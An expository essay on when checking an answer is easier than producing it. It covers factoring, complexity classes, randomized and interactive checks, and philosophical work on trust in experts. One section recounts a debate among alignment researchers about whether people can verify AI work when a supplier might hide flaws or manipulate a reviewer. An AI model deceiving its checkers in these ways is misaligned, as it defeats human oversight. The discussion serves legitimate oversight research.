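# When Checking an Answer Is Easier Than Finding One, and When Checking Becomes Trust

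## Solving, checking and reference standards

Many problems take far more work to solve than to check. Someone who has given up on a crossword can still confirm in a minute that a friend's completed grid fits the clues. People rely on this difference when they hand work to experts, contractors or machines, expecting to judge results they couldn't produce themselves. To do so, they need a standard to judge the result against. If nobody has stated what a good result is, or the only way to find out is to ask a particular person, checking can turn into taking someone's word for it.

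*Solving* means producing an answer to a task from scratch. *Checking*, or verification, means deciding whether a given answer meets the standard for the task. Checking usually takes less effort than solving, and the difference is called the *solve–verify asymmetry*. The *reference standard* is whatever the checker compares the answer with, which may be a rule, an answer key, an instrument, a panel or a single person.

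Medicine uses "reference standard" in nearly the same sense. The HTA Glossary, for people who assess health technology, defines it as the benchmark for judging other tests and gives "gold standard" as a synonym. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) defines a reference standard as the best available method of establishing whether a patient has a condition, whereas a gold standard would be free of error. The distinction is also useful outside medicine, because an answer key can contain a misprint, and anyone who checks against it will then mark a right answer wrong.

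### Factoring 8051

In a high-school contest around 1960, the mathematician Carl Pomerance had five minutes to factor 8051 without a calculator. He tells the story in *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996) to introduce methods for factoring much larger numbers. The slow way is trial division. If 8051 has any factor besides 1 and itself, it has one no larger than its square root, about 90, so a contestant can try the primes in order up to that point. The first 22, from 2 to 79, all leave a remainder. The 23rd, 83, goes into 8051 exactly 97 times.

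Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8051. The checker does not need to know how the factors were found, and the check is just as conclusive if they came from an unreliable person or a faulty program. Pomerance observes that people who factor large numbers do not need to prove that a method works in general, since they can easily test any factor it produces.

Pomerance suspected there was also a shortcut and spent a couple of minutes looking for it, but missed it. The number 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which factors into (90 − 7)(90 + 7). A contestant who sees this can solve the problem with little more work than it takes to check the answer. The size of the asymmetry therefore depends on the methods people have as well as on the task. This trick is quick only when the two factors are close to the number's square root, which is true of few numbers. By Pomerance's account,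 a hard 20-digit number could barely be factored in 1970. By 1994 his own quadratic sieve had factored a 129-digit number, while checking the answer still took just a multiplication.

One qualification concerns the standard. The multiplication shows that 83 and 97 are factors. If the contest had asked for *prime* factors, the checker would also have to confirm that neither number splits further, which takes a few divisions by 2, 3, 5 and 7. A slightly different requirement makes for a different check. (The factor 83 is also a small example of what computer scientists call a certificate, extra information that makes a claim quick to check, here the claim that 8051 is not prime.)

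### Where checking is cheap, and where it is not

Factoring is at the easy-to-check end of a range that the AI researcher Jason Wei described in a July 2025 blog post, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Like factoring, Sudoku is slow to solve and trivial to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum, because the obvious way to check it is to add them again. Some answers take longer to check than to propose. Anyone can recommend a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

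Fact-checking an essay can likewise take longer than writing it. Wei cites Brandolini's law, which holds that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. According to the blog post *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), which quotes Wikipedia, the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini formulated the law in January 2013, after reading a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and then watching a journalist and the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi attack each other on a talk show. The "order of magnitude" is therefore a quip, not a measurement, though the direction seems right to anyone who has tried to correct a careless article.

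Preparation can make a task's answers easier to check. Wei points out that marking a competition mathematics problem is trivial with an answer key, and that a good set of tests spares a programmer from reading someone else's code line by line. Somebody still has to write the key or the tests, and has to know what a right answer would be to do so. But they only have to do this once, and the same key or tests can then be used to check many answers.

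Wei's interest in all this comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by scoring their attempts at a task. He proposes that the ease of training a system to do a task is proportional to how checkable the task is, and he lists five conditions that make it so:

- everyone agrees what good solutions are;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
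- the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
- it is easy to rank solutions from better to worse.

Of these conditions, speed and scale affect how much time and effort it takes to apply a standard. Having a standard to apply requires agreement on what a good solution is, and faster checking can't make up for a lack of agreement. The conditions about tracking quality and ranking solutions also depend on it, because nobody can tell how closely a check tracks quality until people agree on what quality is.

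One of Wei's examples shows how easily the agreement can go unexamined. He says that writing the code for a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, while any layperson can quickly verify that the site works. That is true if "works" means that the pages load and the photographs appear. Most people would also want it to mean that the site keeps passwords secure, and a layperson would not notice if it was leaking them.

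Much research on AI systems assumes an agreed standard. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) remarks that this literature compares generating a solution with verifying one against a standard already supplied. Work on less tractable material has to relax that assumption. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three gaps between producing and checking. The factual gap is between recalling a name and recognising it, and the computational gap is like that between factoring a number and checking its factors. The aesthetic gap, which they note is hard to measure objectively, appears when people recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to explain it, let alone write it.

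*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that the advantage of judging over producing should be larger in creative work, because a writer must search for something both good and new while a judge only has to look at the result. This is plausible as psychology. But the paper concedes that the judge in such fields assesses quality only approximately, so picking the best-rated output raises its expected quality but guarantees nothing. It also assumes that the judge's ratings follow quality at least roughly, which one would like to be able to test.

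### Three ways a standard can fail

A standard may be implicit, unstable or human-dependent. The three often occur together, but they are separate troubles and they have different remedies.

An *implicit criterion* is a requirement that judges apply but have not stated. In baseball, when a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls a strike if the ball passed through the strike zone and a ball if it did not. The major-league rulebook puts the top of the zone midway between the shoulders and the top of the uniform pants, and the bottom at the hollow beneath the kneecap. But *Calling Balls and Strikes* (Tallarita, 2026) collects plenty of evidence that umpires do not call it that way. One guide for umpires advises an upper limit just above the waist for players fifteen and over and a much higher one for twelve-year-olds, although the written definitions for Little League and the major leagues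 are almost identical. A parent who checked the calls against the rulebook would find mistakes that nobody on the field regards as mistakes. This problem is easy to fix because the guide states the criterion. It is harder to fix when judges cannot put what they know into words, which philosophers call tacit knowledge.

An *unstable criterion* changes with time, with the judge or with the answers already seen. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, studied marks at a large American public university whose grading software presents students' work in alphabetical order by surname. After allowing for differences between students, graders and assignments, they found that work graded later received lower scores and harsher comments. When graders worked from Z to A, students at the front of the alphabet were disadvantaged instead, so differences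 between the students themselves are unlikely to explain the effect. The effect is small: KQED, a public broadcaster, put the surname gap at about 0.6 points out of 100. Students graded later also complained more about their marks, which Pei and colleagues take as a sign that the grading got worse, rather than that graders got better at spotting errors. Under either explanation, two identical essays could receive different marks depending on when they were graded, so a student checking a mark would need to know which point in the grading to take as the standard.

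A *human-dependent standard* is one that people can consult only by asking certain individuals for their verdict. In a baseball story, the umpire Bill Klem hesitated over a pitch, and the impatient batter asked whether it was a ball or a strike. Klem replied, "Sonny, it ain't nothing 'til I call it." If Klem was right, a player who doubted the call could check it only by asking Klem. Tallarita thinks Klem was wrong about baseball, because umpires answer to rules, shared practices and unwritten principles. Players and managers argue with umpires on that basis, which would be pointless if the call created the fact. Klem's remark better describes a customer's verdict on a haircut.

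There is a close parallel in information theory. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, considers a request X and the output Y that the person making it wants. The "reliability ceiling" is R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output and I(X;Y) is the part of it that the request resolves. What is left over divides in two:

1 − R* = δᵣ + δᵤ

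The first term, δᵣ, is uncertainty that more context could remove, such as a clearer specification for a piece of code. The second, δᵤ, is uncertainty that arises because the right output depends on the reader or the culture at the time. Tasks with neither are fully verifiable, tasks with only δᵣ are "ideally verifiable", and tasks with any δᵤ are unverifiable.

Implicit criteria belong mostly under δᵣ, since stating them would close the gap. Human-dependent standards fall only partly under δᵣ. A customer may have definite tastes, which Majumdar would count as missing context, and still be the only person who can report them. To someone checking the work, definite tastes that only the customer can report are not much more useful than indefinite ones.

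None of this applies to a check that has a settled standard but takes a lot of time, money or skill. Researchers can say fairly exactly what would count as a benefit of the diet, for example, but a trial takes years. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), on scientists who delegate research to AI agents, argues that the tasks most worth delegating are also the hardest to verify. Most of its examples are hard in this practical sense. Comparing a literature summary with the original papers takes time, and judging whether a statistical analysis suits the data requires the same knowledge as choosing the analysis. But the papers exist, and a second statistician can examine the data. More time, money or skill would settle these questions, but would only produce more verdicts if there were no settled standard.

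### Trust, and how much of it

In practice, a person who lacks the resources to check an answer is in much the same position as a person who has no standard to check it against, because both end up relying on somebody's verdict. *Trust* here means reliance on a verdict that one cannot test independently. An *independent test* distinguishes good verdicts from bad without using the judgement being tested. Trust may be entirely reasonable, and it comes in degrees. An editor who looks up ten of an author's two hundred citations trusts the author for the other hundred and ninety, with somewhat better grounds than before. A patient who cannot assess a diagnosis may still know how often the same doctor's earlier diagnoses turned out right.

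In 2026 the major leagues began letting players appeal ball and strike calls to the Automated Ball-Strike System, which tracks the pitch by machine. KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* reports that players made 10,557 challenges over the season and the system overturned 5,686 calls, or 54%. Players choose which calls to dispute, so this is not the umpires' error rate. In April, CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* reported that players were challenging about one ball-or-strike call in 39, with the same 54% success rate, so the system was reversing about 1.4% of all such calls. A batter who lets a call stand is still trusting the umpire, but less than in 2025, when players could not appeal.

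Tallarita suspects that the machine replaces the umpires' old standard rather than testing it. He writes that the picture of the umpire as a mere reporter of facts could become accurate, but only because baseball would have become a different game.

The value of a checker's approval depends on the difference between how often it passes good answers and how often it passes bad ones. Suppose that half of a contractor's answers are good. A checker who passes 90% of the good answers and 50% of the bad ones raises the share of good answers among those passed to 64%. A checker who passes 90% of both leaves it at 50%, however confident the verdicts sound. To estimate the two pass rates, somebody has to know which answers were good. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) could estimate them for AI models judging one another's solutions because they used only problems with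 objective answers, which they withheld from the judging models. They found that the errors of stronger models were harder to catch, so a checker's record on weak work is a poor guide to its record on strong work.

Without a settled standard, there is no list of right answers, so the pass rates are unknown. One can ask a second judge, but two judges may agree only because they share a mistake. We therefore need evidence of when a check adds assurance beyond the word of the person or system giving the verdict.

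## What computation theory proves about cheap checking

Some of the firmest evidence of this kind comes from theoretical computer science, where researchers can prove how much work a check takes and how often it will accept a wrong answer.

### P, NP and certificates

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes someone at Meta who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, a group called a clique. The employee can see who is friends with whom, but there are far too many groups of 300 to try them all, and nobody knows a much faster method. But if a colleague hands over 300 names, checking them takes only 44,850 lookups, one for each pair.

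Theorists call a method efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If the time grows as the square of the length, doubling the length quadruples the time. If the time grows as 2ⁿ for an input of n items, adding one item doubles it, and a hundred items would take about 10³⁰ steps.

*P* is the class of yes-or-no questions that some method can always answer in polynomial time. *NP* is the class of questions for which every true "yes" has a short *certificate* that a checker can confirm in polynomial time. The definition also requires that no certificate can make the checker accept a false "yes", as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* points out. The general question of whether a network contains a clique of a given size is in NP, because a list of the clique's members is a certificate.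 Every question in P is also in NP, because the checker can answer it directly, without a certificate.

The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, meaning that whenever an answer is quick to check, it is also quick to find. Tens of thousands of problems, including the clique problem and the search for the shortest tour of a list of cities, either all have fast methods or all lack them, because a fast method for any one would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

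The P versus NP question was still open on December 3, 2026, when Fortnow wrote that it had become the biggest open problem in mathematics. Most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP (Basu and Sabin, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, 2026), and much of modern encryption relies on certain problems being hard to solve. Fortnow shares the belief but does not expect to live to see a proof, because it would have to rule out every efficient method, including those nobody has thought of. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, had written a week earlier in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that a proof "is not far".

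Aaronson (2026) wrote *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* in response to a run of results from AI systems. On November 23 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, which he describes as an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that theorists had regarded as a warm-up since the 1970s. Eurasia Review uses a road map to explain how the two problems differ. Each road has a symbol, and each possible tour has a product, found by multiplying the symbols along it. The new theorem shows that computing the sum of these products over all tours takes more than a polynomial number of arithmetic operations. But deciding whether one affordable tour exists doesn't require the sum, so P versus NP remains open.

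A result from October, by contrast, showed that the gap between solving and checking was smaller than most experts thought on one of the most closely studied problems in the field. The problem, 3-SAT, is to set n on/off switches so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Many theorists had assumed that the worst cases take time 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0. OpenAI found a faster method, with an exponent of order n·log log n/√(log n), according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also on Computational Complexity. The method still takes far more than polynomial time.

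Settling P versus NP might matter less in practice than one would expect. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through a method too slow to use. Or P ≠ NP could be true while existing software already handles the cases people care about. The classes describe how quickly the work grows in the worst case, but a person deciding whether to delegate a particular job needs to know how hard that job is.

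### One example, or none at all

On March 18, 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the map data could check the length by adding up the distances, but proving that no tour was shorter took another fourteen months. By June 2003, Eurasia Review recounts, researchers had shown that every tour must be at least 855,528 units long, so Helsgaun's was at most 69 units longer than the shortest possible. In May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer, they proved that his tour was the shortest.

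One example proves that something exists, but proving that nothing of the kind exists requires ruling out every candidate. The class *co-NP* contains the questions for which a true "no" has a short, quickly checkable certificate. One such question is "Is this tour the shortest?", because a shorter tour proves that the answer is no. Another is "Is this program free of flaws?", at least for a program that runs quickly on inputs of limited length, because one input that makes it fail proves that it has a flaw. Nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would work for every true "yes" to such questions. If P equals NP, then NP equals co-NP, so a proof that NP and co-NP differ would also prove that P and NP differ.

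The form of a claim does not always show how hard it is to check. Mathematicians have found fast ways to test whether a number is prime, even though calling a number prime means claiming that no smaller number except 1 divides it, which looks hard to check. These tests rely on structure that someone had to discover, and nobody has found anything comparable for most claims that a program has no flaw.

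The limit case is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can answer this correctly for all programs. If a program H could, a programmer could use it to write a program D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text. If it would, D loops forever, and if not, D stops. When D runs on its own text, it must therefore loop forever if it stops, and stop if it loops forever. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

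Here too, only one of the two answers is hard to confirm. Anyone who runs a program that stops will eventually see it stop, but if a program never stops, an observer may wait forever without learning so, and no general method can detect this in every case. Many individual programs are still easy to judge, which doesn't contradict the theorem. For example, a program with no loops and no calls to itself obviously stops.

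### Checking a matrix product with coin flips

A check can take much less computation if the checker accepts a tiny chance of error. The standard example is a method that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s. It checks a claim that a matrix C, a square table of numbers, is the product of two others, A and B. The schoolbook method computes each entry of the product from a row of A and a column of B. If the matrices have 1,000 rows and columns, each of the million entries takes 1,000 multiplications, for a total of a billion.

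Freivalds' check does not recompute the product. The checker flips a coin 1,000 times to make a random list r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. In symbols, the checker tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

Each of the three steps multiplies a matrix by a list, which takes a million multiplications, so one round costs about three million.

The check can miss a mistake for some choices of r. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the supplier's C has 51 instead of 50. If r is (1, 1), A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94), so the check catches the mistake. If r is (1, 0), both are (19, 43) and the check misses it, because the zero in r multiplies the column of C that contains the mistake.

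If C is wrong, a round misses the error at most half of the time, however large C is. Suppose the coin flip for a wrong entry's column comes last. Whatever the other flips were, changing this one from 0 to 1 shifts the difference between the two sides, in that entry's row, by exactly the size of the error, so the difference can't be zero for both values. Twenty independent rounds let a wrong product through with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, and take about 60 million multiplications.

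Freivalds' method has proven pass rates, unlike the AI judges that Zhou and colleagues studied. A correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes less than once in a million. These rates hold whether the error is accidental or deliberate. The only condition is that the supplier doesn't know the coin flips before handing over C, because anyone who knew r could construct a wrong matrix that passes.

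How much work the check saves depends on how fast matrices can be multiplied. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply them in about n^2.81 operations, which reduces the billion operations for n = 1,000 to about 270 million. Researchers kept lowering the exponent, and Maier (2026) writes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many expected it to reach 2. Multiplying would then have taken little more work than checking, at least for very large matrices.

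In November 2026, OpenAI proved a lower bound on the work needed to multiply two n×n matrices. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post by Bill Gasarch on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that any arithmetic circuit for the task (a fixed sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions) needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. The work in one round of Freivalds' check grows only as n². This is a rare case in which theorists have proved that solving takes more work than checking without relying on an unproved assumption like P ≠ NP.

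The bound is less impressive at practical sizes. For n = 1,000 it is about 2.8 million operations, slightly less than a single round of checking. It guarantees that twenty rounds take fewer operations than any possible multiplication method only for matrices with more than 200 million rows. The large saving in operations at n = 1,000 is relative to known multiplication methods. Gasarch adds that nobody has proved a similar bound for Boolean circuits, which work on bits.

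### Testing a prover one does not trust

In Freivalds' check, the supplier only provides an answer. A checker who can also ask questions can do much more. In an *interactive proof*, a checker with limited computing power questions a *prover*, who may have unlimited power and may be lying. The checker's advantage is that the prover must answer before seeing the checker's next random choice.

Suppose a prover claims that no renaming of the points in one large network would turn it into another. The number of possible renamings is enormous. To test the claim, the checker secretly flips a coin to choose one of the networks, shuffles the names of its points, and asks the prover which network it came from. If the networks differ in more than their names, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they don't, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which network the checker chose, so the prover can only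 guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million.

A more general technique checks claims about how many settings of the variables satisfy a formula, including the claim that none do. For example, if x and y can each be 0 or 1, three of the four settings satisfy the formula "x or y". The expression x + y − xy equals 1 for those three settings and 0 for the fourth, so its values add up to 3. A dishonest prover might claim that they add up to 4.

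1. The checker asks for the total over both values of y, with x left as a variable. The true answer is x + 1, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3, which would give the prover away. The prover sends 2x + 1 instead, whose values add up to 4.
2. The checker picks a random number for x from a large range, say 5. The false expression gives 11, where the true one gives 6, so the prover now has to defend 11.
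3. The checker asks for the original expression with x = 5 and y left as a variable. The truth is 5 − 4y, whose values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 6. The prover needs 11 and sends 5 + y.
4. The checker picks a random y, say 8, and works out x + y − xy directly. It comes to −27. The prover's expression gives 13, and the lie is out.

The prover had to make a second false claim to support the first. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false claim goes undetected in a round only if the checker picks the one number where the true and false expressions agree. With a million numbers to choose from, this prover has at most a two in a million chance of going undetected. Longer formulas give curves that can cross more often, but the checker can compensate by choosing from a larger range. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ settings, but the checker needs only 100 rounds.

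Theorists have proved that the questions with interactive proofs are exactly those a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. *Open No More* (2026), on Computational Complexity, states this result in passing as IP = PSPACE. PSPACE includes all of NP and co-NP, so a weak checker can become nearly certain that a network contains no clique of a given size, if a prover can answer its questions. Answering them may take an astronomical amount of computation, and if no available prover can do it, the claim stays unconfirmed even if it is true.

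A related idea, *program checking*, gets around part of the halting problem by having the user check each answer as it comes, rather than prove the program right for all inputs. A company with unreliable matrix software could check every matrix product with Freivalds' method. This would not prove the software free of bugs, but it would catch nearly every wrong product before the company relied on it.

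### The dispute between Wentworth and Christiano

In 2022, the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano discussed how much of this carries over to ordinary delegation. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, and both were interested in whether people could safely hand work to AI systems and check the results. Wentworth opened with a post called *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation in General*. He thought that people had drawn too much comfort from P versus NP. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it means little that checking is easier than solving within that class.

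His counterexample was the halting problem. Writing a program that halts is trivial. Deciding whether any given program halts is impossible in general.

Another commenter proposed semiprimes, numbers with exactly two prime factors, like 8051. You can make a large one by multiplying two large primes. Someone who receives only the product has no known quick way to confirm that it is a semiprime without factoring it. The difficulty arises because whoever made the number knew the factors and could have supplied them as a certificate, but didn't.

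Christiano replied similarly that if he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches, he does not need to decide whether it qualifies. He can ask for a taller one. If he asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, he can send it back and wait for one that obviously halts. He added that most people's confidence in checking comes from everyday experience rather than complexity theory. People see that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, and that investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it.

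Wentworth answered that the main trouble was adversarial inputs, not borderline cases. A checking method has to work for every input it might receive, and an adversary will look for the ones on which it fails. The adversary would also try to fool the person, not just the formal check, so answers that look obviously right might be the most dangerous. He also doubted the everyday examples, arguing that reviewing seems easy because nobody expects reviewers to find every mistake. Hardly anyone would consider themselves competent to review if missing a mistake carried the death penalty.

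Christiano responded that nobody would be competent to write papers by that standard either. He thought delegation required a meaningful chance of catching fraud. He accepted that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to search everywhere. But he argued that a security flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has found it, and that other AI systems could do the searching. He challenged Wentworth to produce a flaw that remained hard to confirm after someone had pointed it out.

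Wentworth thought that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws even if they were common, so a lack of examples was weak evidence that they were rare. He took the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people often can't recognise a mistake in an argument even when a lawyer explains it. Another commenter said the problem may be that courts do a poor job of telling juries what standard to apply. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred. He pointed out that someone who claims to have found a software vulnerability can prove it by carrying out the attack.

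A third participant raised the objection that seems hardest to answer. If an AI system keeps pointing out problems in a program and people keep fixing them, when do they learn that the program does what they want? Confirming a flaw proves that one exists, but the customer wants to know that none are left.

A critic's failure to find a flaw is still useful evidence if people know how reliable the critic is. Suppose that one program in five has a serious flaw and the critic finds 90% of such flaws. When the critic reports nothing, the chance of a flaw drops from 20% to about 2.4%. But the 90% figure usually comes from tests on known flaws, and an adversary can make it meaningless by choosing flaws that this critic tends to miss.

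Christiano's policy of sending back doubtful answers is sound if "obviously right" means that the answer comes with a proof or passes a check like Freivalds', whose error rate holds against any supplier. However, the customer will reject some good answers and may wait a long time for an acceptable one. If "obviously right" means only that the customer looked the answer over and felt satisfied, Wentworth's objection applies, because a clever supplier can manipulate that feeling. So Christiano and Wentworth disagree less about computation than about which of these tests people will have when they delegate real work.

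### The property comes first

All of these theorems assume that someone has fixed and formally stated the property to be checked before the check begins. Freivalds' method tests whether C is the product AB. The order of multiplication matters for matrices, so if the customer needed BA, twenty successful rounds would give near-certainty about the wrong product. A customer who changed the requirement after seeing C could not rely on the one-in-a-million figure either, because it applies to the original equation.

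The same issue arises when computers check mathematical proofs. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), on Computational Complexity, Gasarch warns that someone may mistranslate a theorem into the language of Lean, a proof-checking program, and that Lean might then confirm a different theorem from the one intended.

Wei's first condition for an easily checkable task is agreement on what a good solution is, and complexity theory assumes that agreement. Helsgaun's tour is the shortest under a particular table of distances between places. A driver might also care about closed roads and delivery times, which the 85 years of processing did not cover.

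## Philosophical arguments that some checks rest on trust

The theorems about efficient checking apply once someone has defined what counts as a right answer. Philosophers have long asked how anyone could justify that definition, and some have concluded that in certain fields an outsider has to trust the people who claim to know.

### The problem of the criterion

Suppose someone wants to throw the rotten apples out of a barrel. A person who can already recognise a rotten apple can start sorting. Anyone else needs a test, such as whether the apple feels firm. But to find out whether firmness is a reliable sign, they need some apples they already know are good.

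The problem of the criterion raises two questions: what do we know, and how do we decide, in a particular case, whether we know? The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm* explains that each question seems to need an answer to the other first. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, called this one of the most difficult problems in philosophy and found every solution unappealing. *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on Chisholm's "The Problem of the Criterion"* notes that the example of sorting good apples from bad, used to illustrate the problem, comes from Descartes.

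A sceptic concludes that nobody can answer either question. A *methodist* starts with a criterion and accepts whatever follows from it. Locke and Hume, for instance, held that knowledge of the world has to come from sense experience. A *particularist*, like Chisholm, starts with particular cases. The philosopher G. E. Moore held up a hand and was surer that it was a hand than he could be of any theory that implied he didn't know it.

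Both responses have problems. A methodist can't defend the criterion by saying it gives the right verdicts, because that would require knowing some right verdicts without it. A particularist has no argument to give someone who disputes the starting cases. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) adds that particularists may end up with a theory that classifies all cases correctly without explaining why each belongs where it does.

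The same choice comes up in ordinary checking. Suppose a marking scheme gives top marks to an essay that every teacher at the school thinks is dreadful. A methodist would keep the mark, while a particularist would rewrite the scheme. Most schools would probably adjust both the scheme and their opinions of the essays until the two fit. Moral philosophers call this procedure reflective equilibrium. Sarah McGrath (2023), summarising her book *Moral Knowledge*, argues that it can't be the original source of moral knowledge. Someone can follow it impeccably and still reason badly, so the method is promising only if some of their starting judgements are already justified.

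The problem of the criterion affects every standard, including multiplication, so it can't explain why some checks are worse than others. Checks differ in who can supply the starting points. Anyone who doubts that 83 × 97 is 8051 can add up 83 rows of 97, or use a calculator, and will have their own reasons for accepting the result. Physicists have no such second method when a new instrument is the only way to detect an effect. Someone who can't tell a good diagnosis from a bad one has to rely on other people's verdicts as a starting point.

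### Relying on someone else's reasons

John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, thought that most of what anyone believes rests on trusting that other people have good reasons. His example is the belief that laetrile, a supposed cancer drug, does not cure cancer. A cancer researcher has studies that support this belief. A layperson has never seen the studies and might not understand them, but may have good reasons to believe that the researcher has good reasons. Hardwig argues that this makes the layperson's belief rational.

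B's reasons support the claim that A has done the necessary research. They do not strengthen the case against laetrile, so Hardwig declines to call them evidence about laetrile. He admits that others might use the word "evidence" more broadly, but even then B's reasons are worth nothing unless A's are sound.

B could perhaps look into any one subject personally, but a person who insisted on doing this for everything would end up with crude and untested beliefs, which Hardwig considers less rational than deferring. Asking other experts about A is sensible, but it only lengthens the chain of reliance. Hardwig even says that a layperson must sometimes accept that an objection is bad when it still seems good to them. The main exception is evidence that the expert is lying, biased or protecting colleagues. Such accusations matter more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, who can test the argument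 itself.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig gives the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, which reports how often a beam of light produced "charmed" particles. William Bugg, one of the physicists, told him that the team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and another 50 on collecting data. Five groups then examined more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 events to find 47 that counted. One group spent 60 person-years on about a third of the data. The work therefore took at least 160 person-years, or four working lives, and many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

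Hardwig offers two answers to the question of who knows the result, and leaves the reader to choose. Either individuals can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the community as a whole knows the result.

No one person could check the whole experiment in this example, but other physicists could still test its result. Bugg expected another group to measure the particles' lifespan considerably better within three years, using a different technique. A layperson reading about it would still have had to trust the physicists. Much of the dependence Hardwig describes comes from a shortage of time, money or training, not from the lack of a standard.

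### How a novice might choose between experts

Hardwig has little advice for laypeople when experts disagree. If they can't rank the experts, they must suspend belief or choose on some basis that isn't rational. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice can do better without becoming an expert, and discusses five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, the opinions of people who assess experts (including the credentials they award), the experts' interests, and their track records.

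A novice usually can't judge the experts' arguments directly, because judging the premises requires knowledge of the field. They may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. This is some sign of greater knowledge, but Goldman warns that a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give the same impression. A novice can more easily find out about the experts' interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap is a good reason for caution, but a novice can't tell from it which reports were wrong. Companies may also choose to sponsor work on their more promising drugs.

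The agreement of other experts looks like better evidence than it often is. Let H be the disputed claim and X an expert who believes it. The weight of X's opinion depends on the ratio

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

Suppose X would believe H 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 2, so a novice who started at even odds should now think H about 67% likely. A second expert, Y, agrees. The novice should multiply the odds by a further ratio:

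P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is false)

If Y investigated separately and is as reliable as X, this ratio is also 2, and the probability rises to 80%. If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and Y's agreement adds nothing. The ratio is also 1 if Y follows X only 40% of the time but is equally likely to do so whether X is right or wrong, so even a thousand such followers would add nothing.

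A second expert's agreement can support a claim without being completely independent of the first expert's view. The second expert might hear the first's reasons, look for faults the first had missed, and agree only after finding none. But experts in a field often share teachers and sources, so a novice who counts how many experts agree also needs to know how they came to agree. The same is true of credentials, because they largely record the agreement of the people who award them.

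Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. To use one, a novice needs to know which of the expert's past answers were right. Goldman points out that novices can sometimes check a statement later, even if they couldn't when it was made. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. Likewise, a car owner who has no idea what is wrong with the engine can tell whether it starts after the repair, but not whether all the work on the bill was necessary.

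Such successes are hard to attribute to luck when there are many possible answers. A doctor who picks an effective medicine, for example, has chosen it from tens of thousands. But a patient may recover without treatment, so Goldman's novice has to see that treated patients recover faster than untreated ones. Once some experts have proved themselves, a novice also has grounds to trust the people those experts train and recommend. Goldman admits that novices often can't get experts' track records. A juror, for instance, can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

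### Cognitive islands

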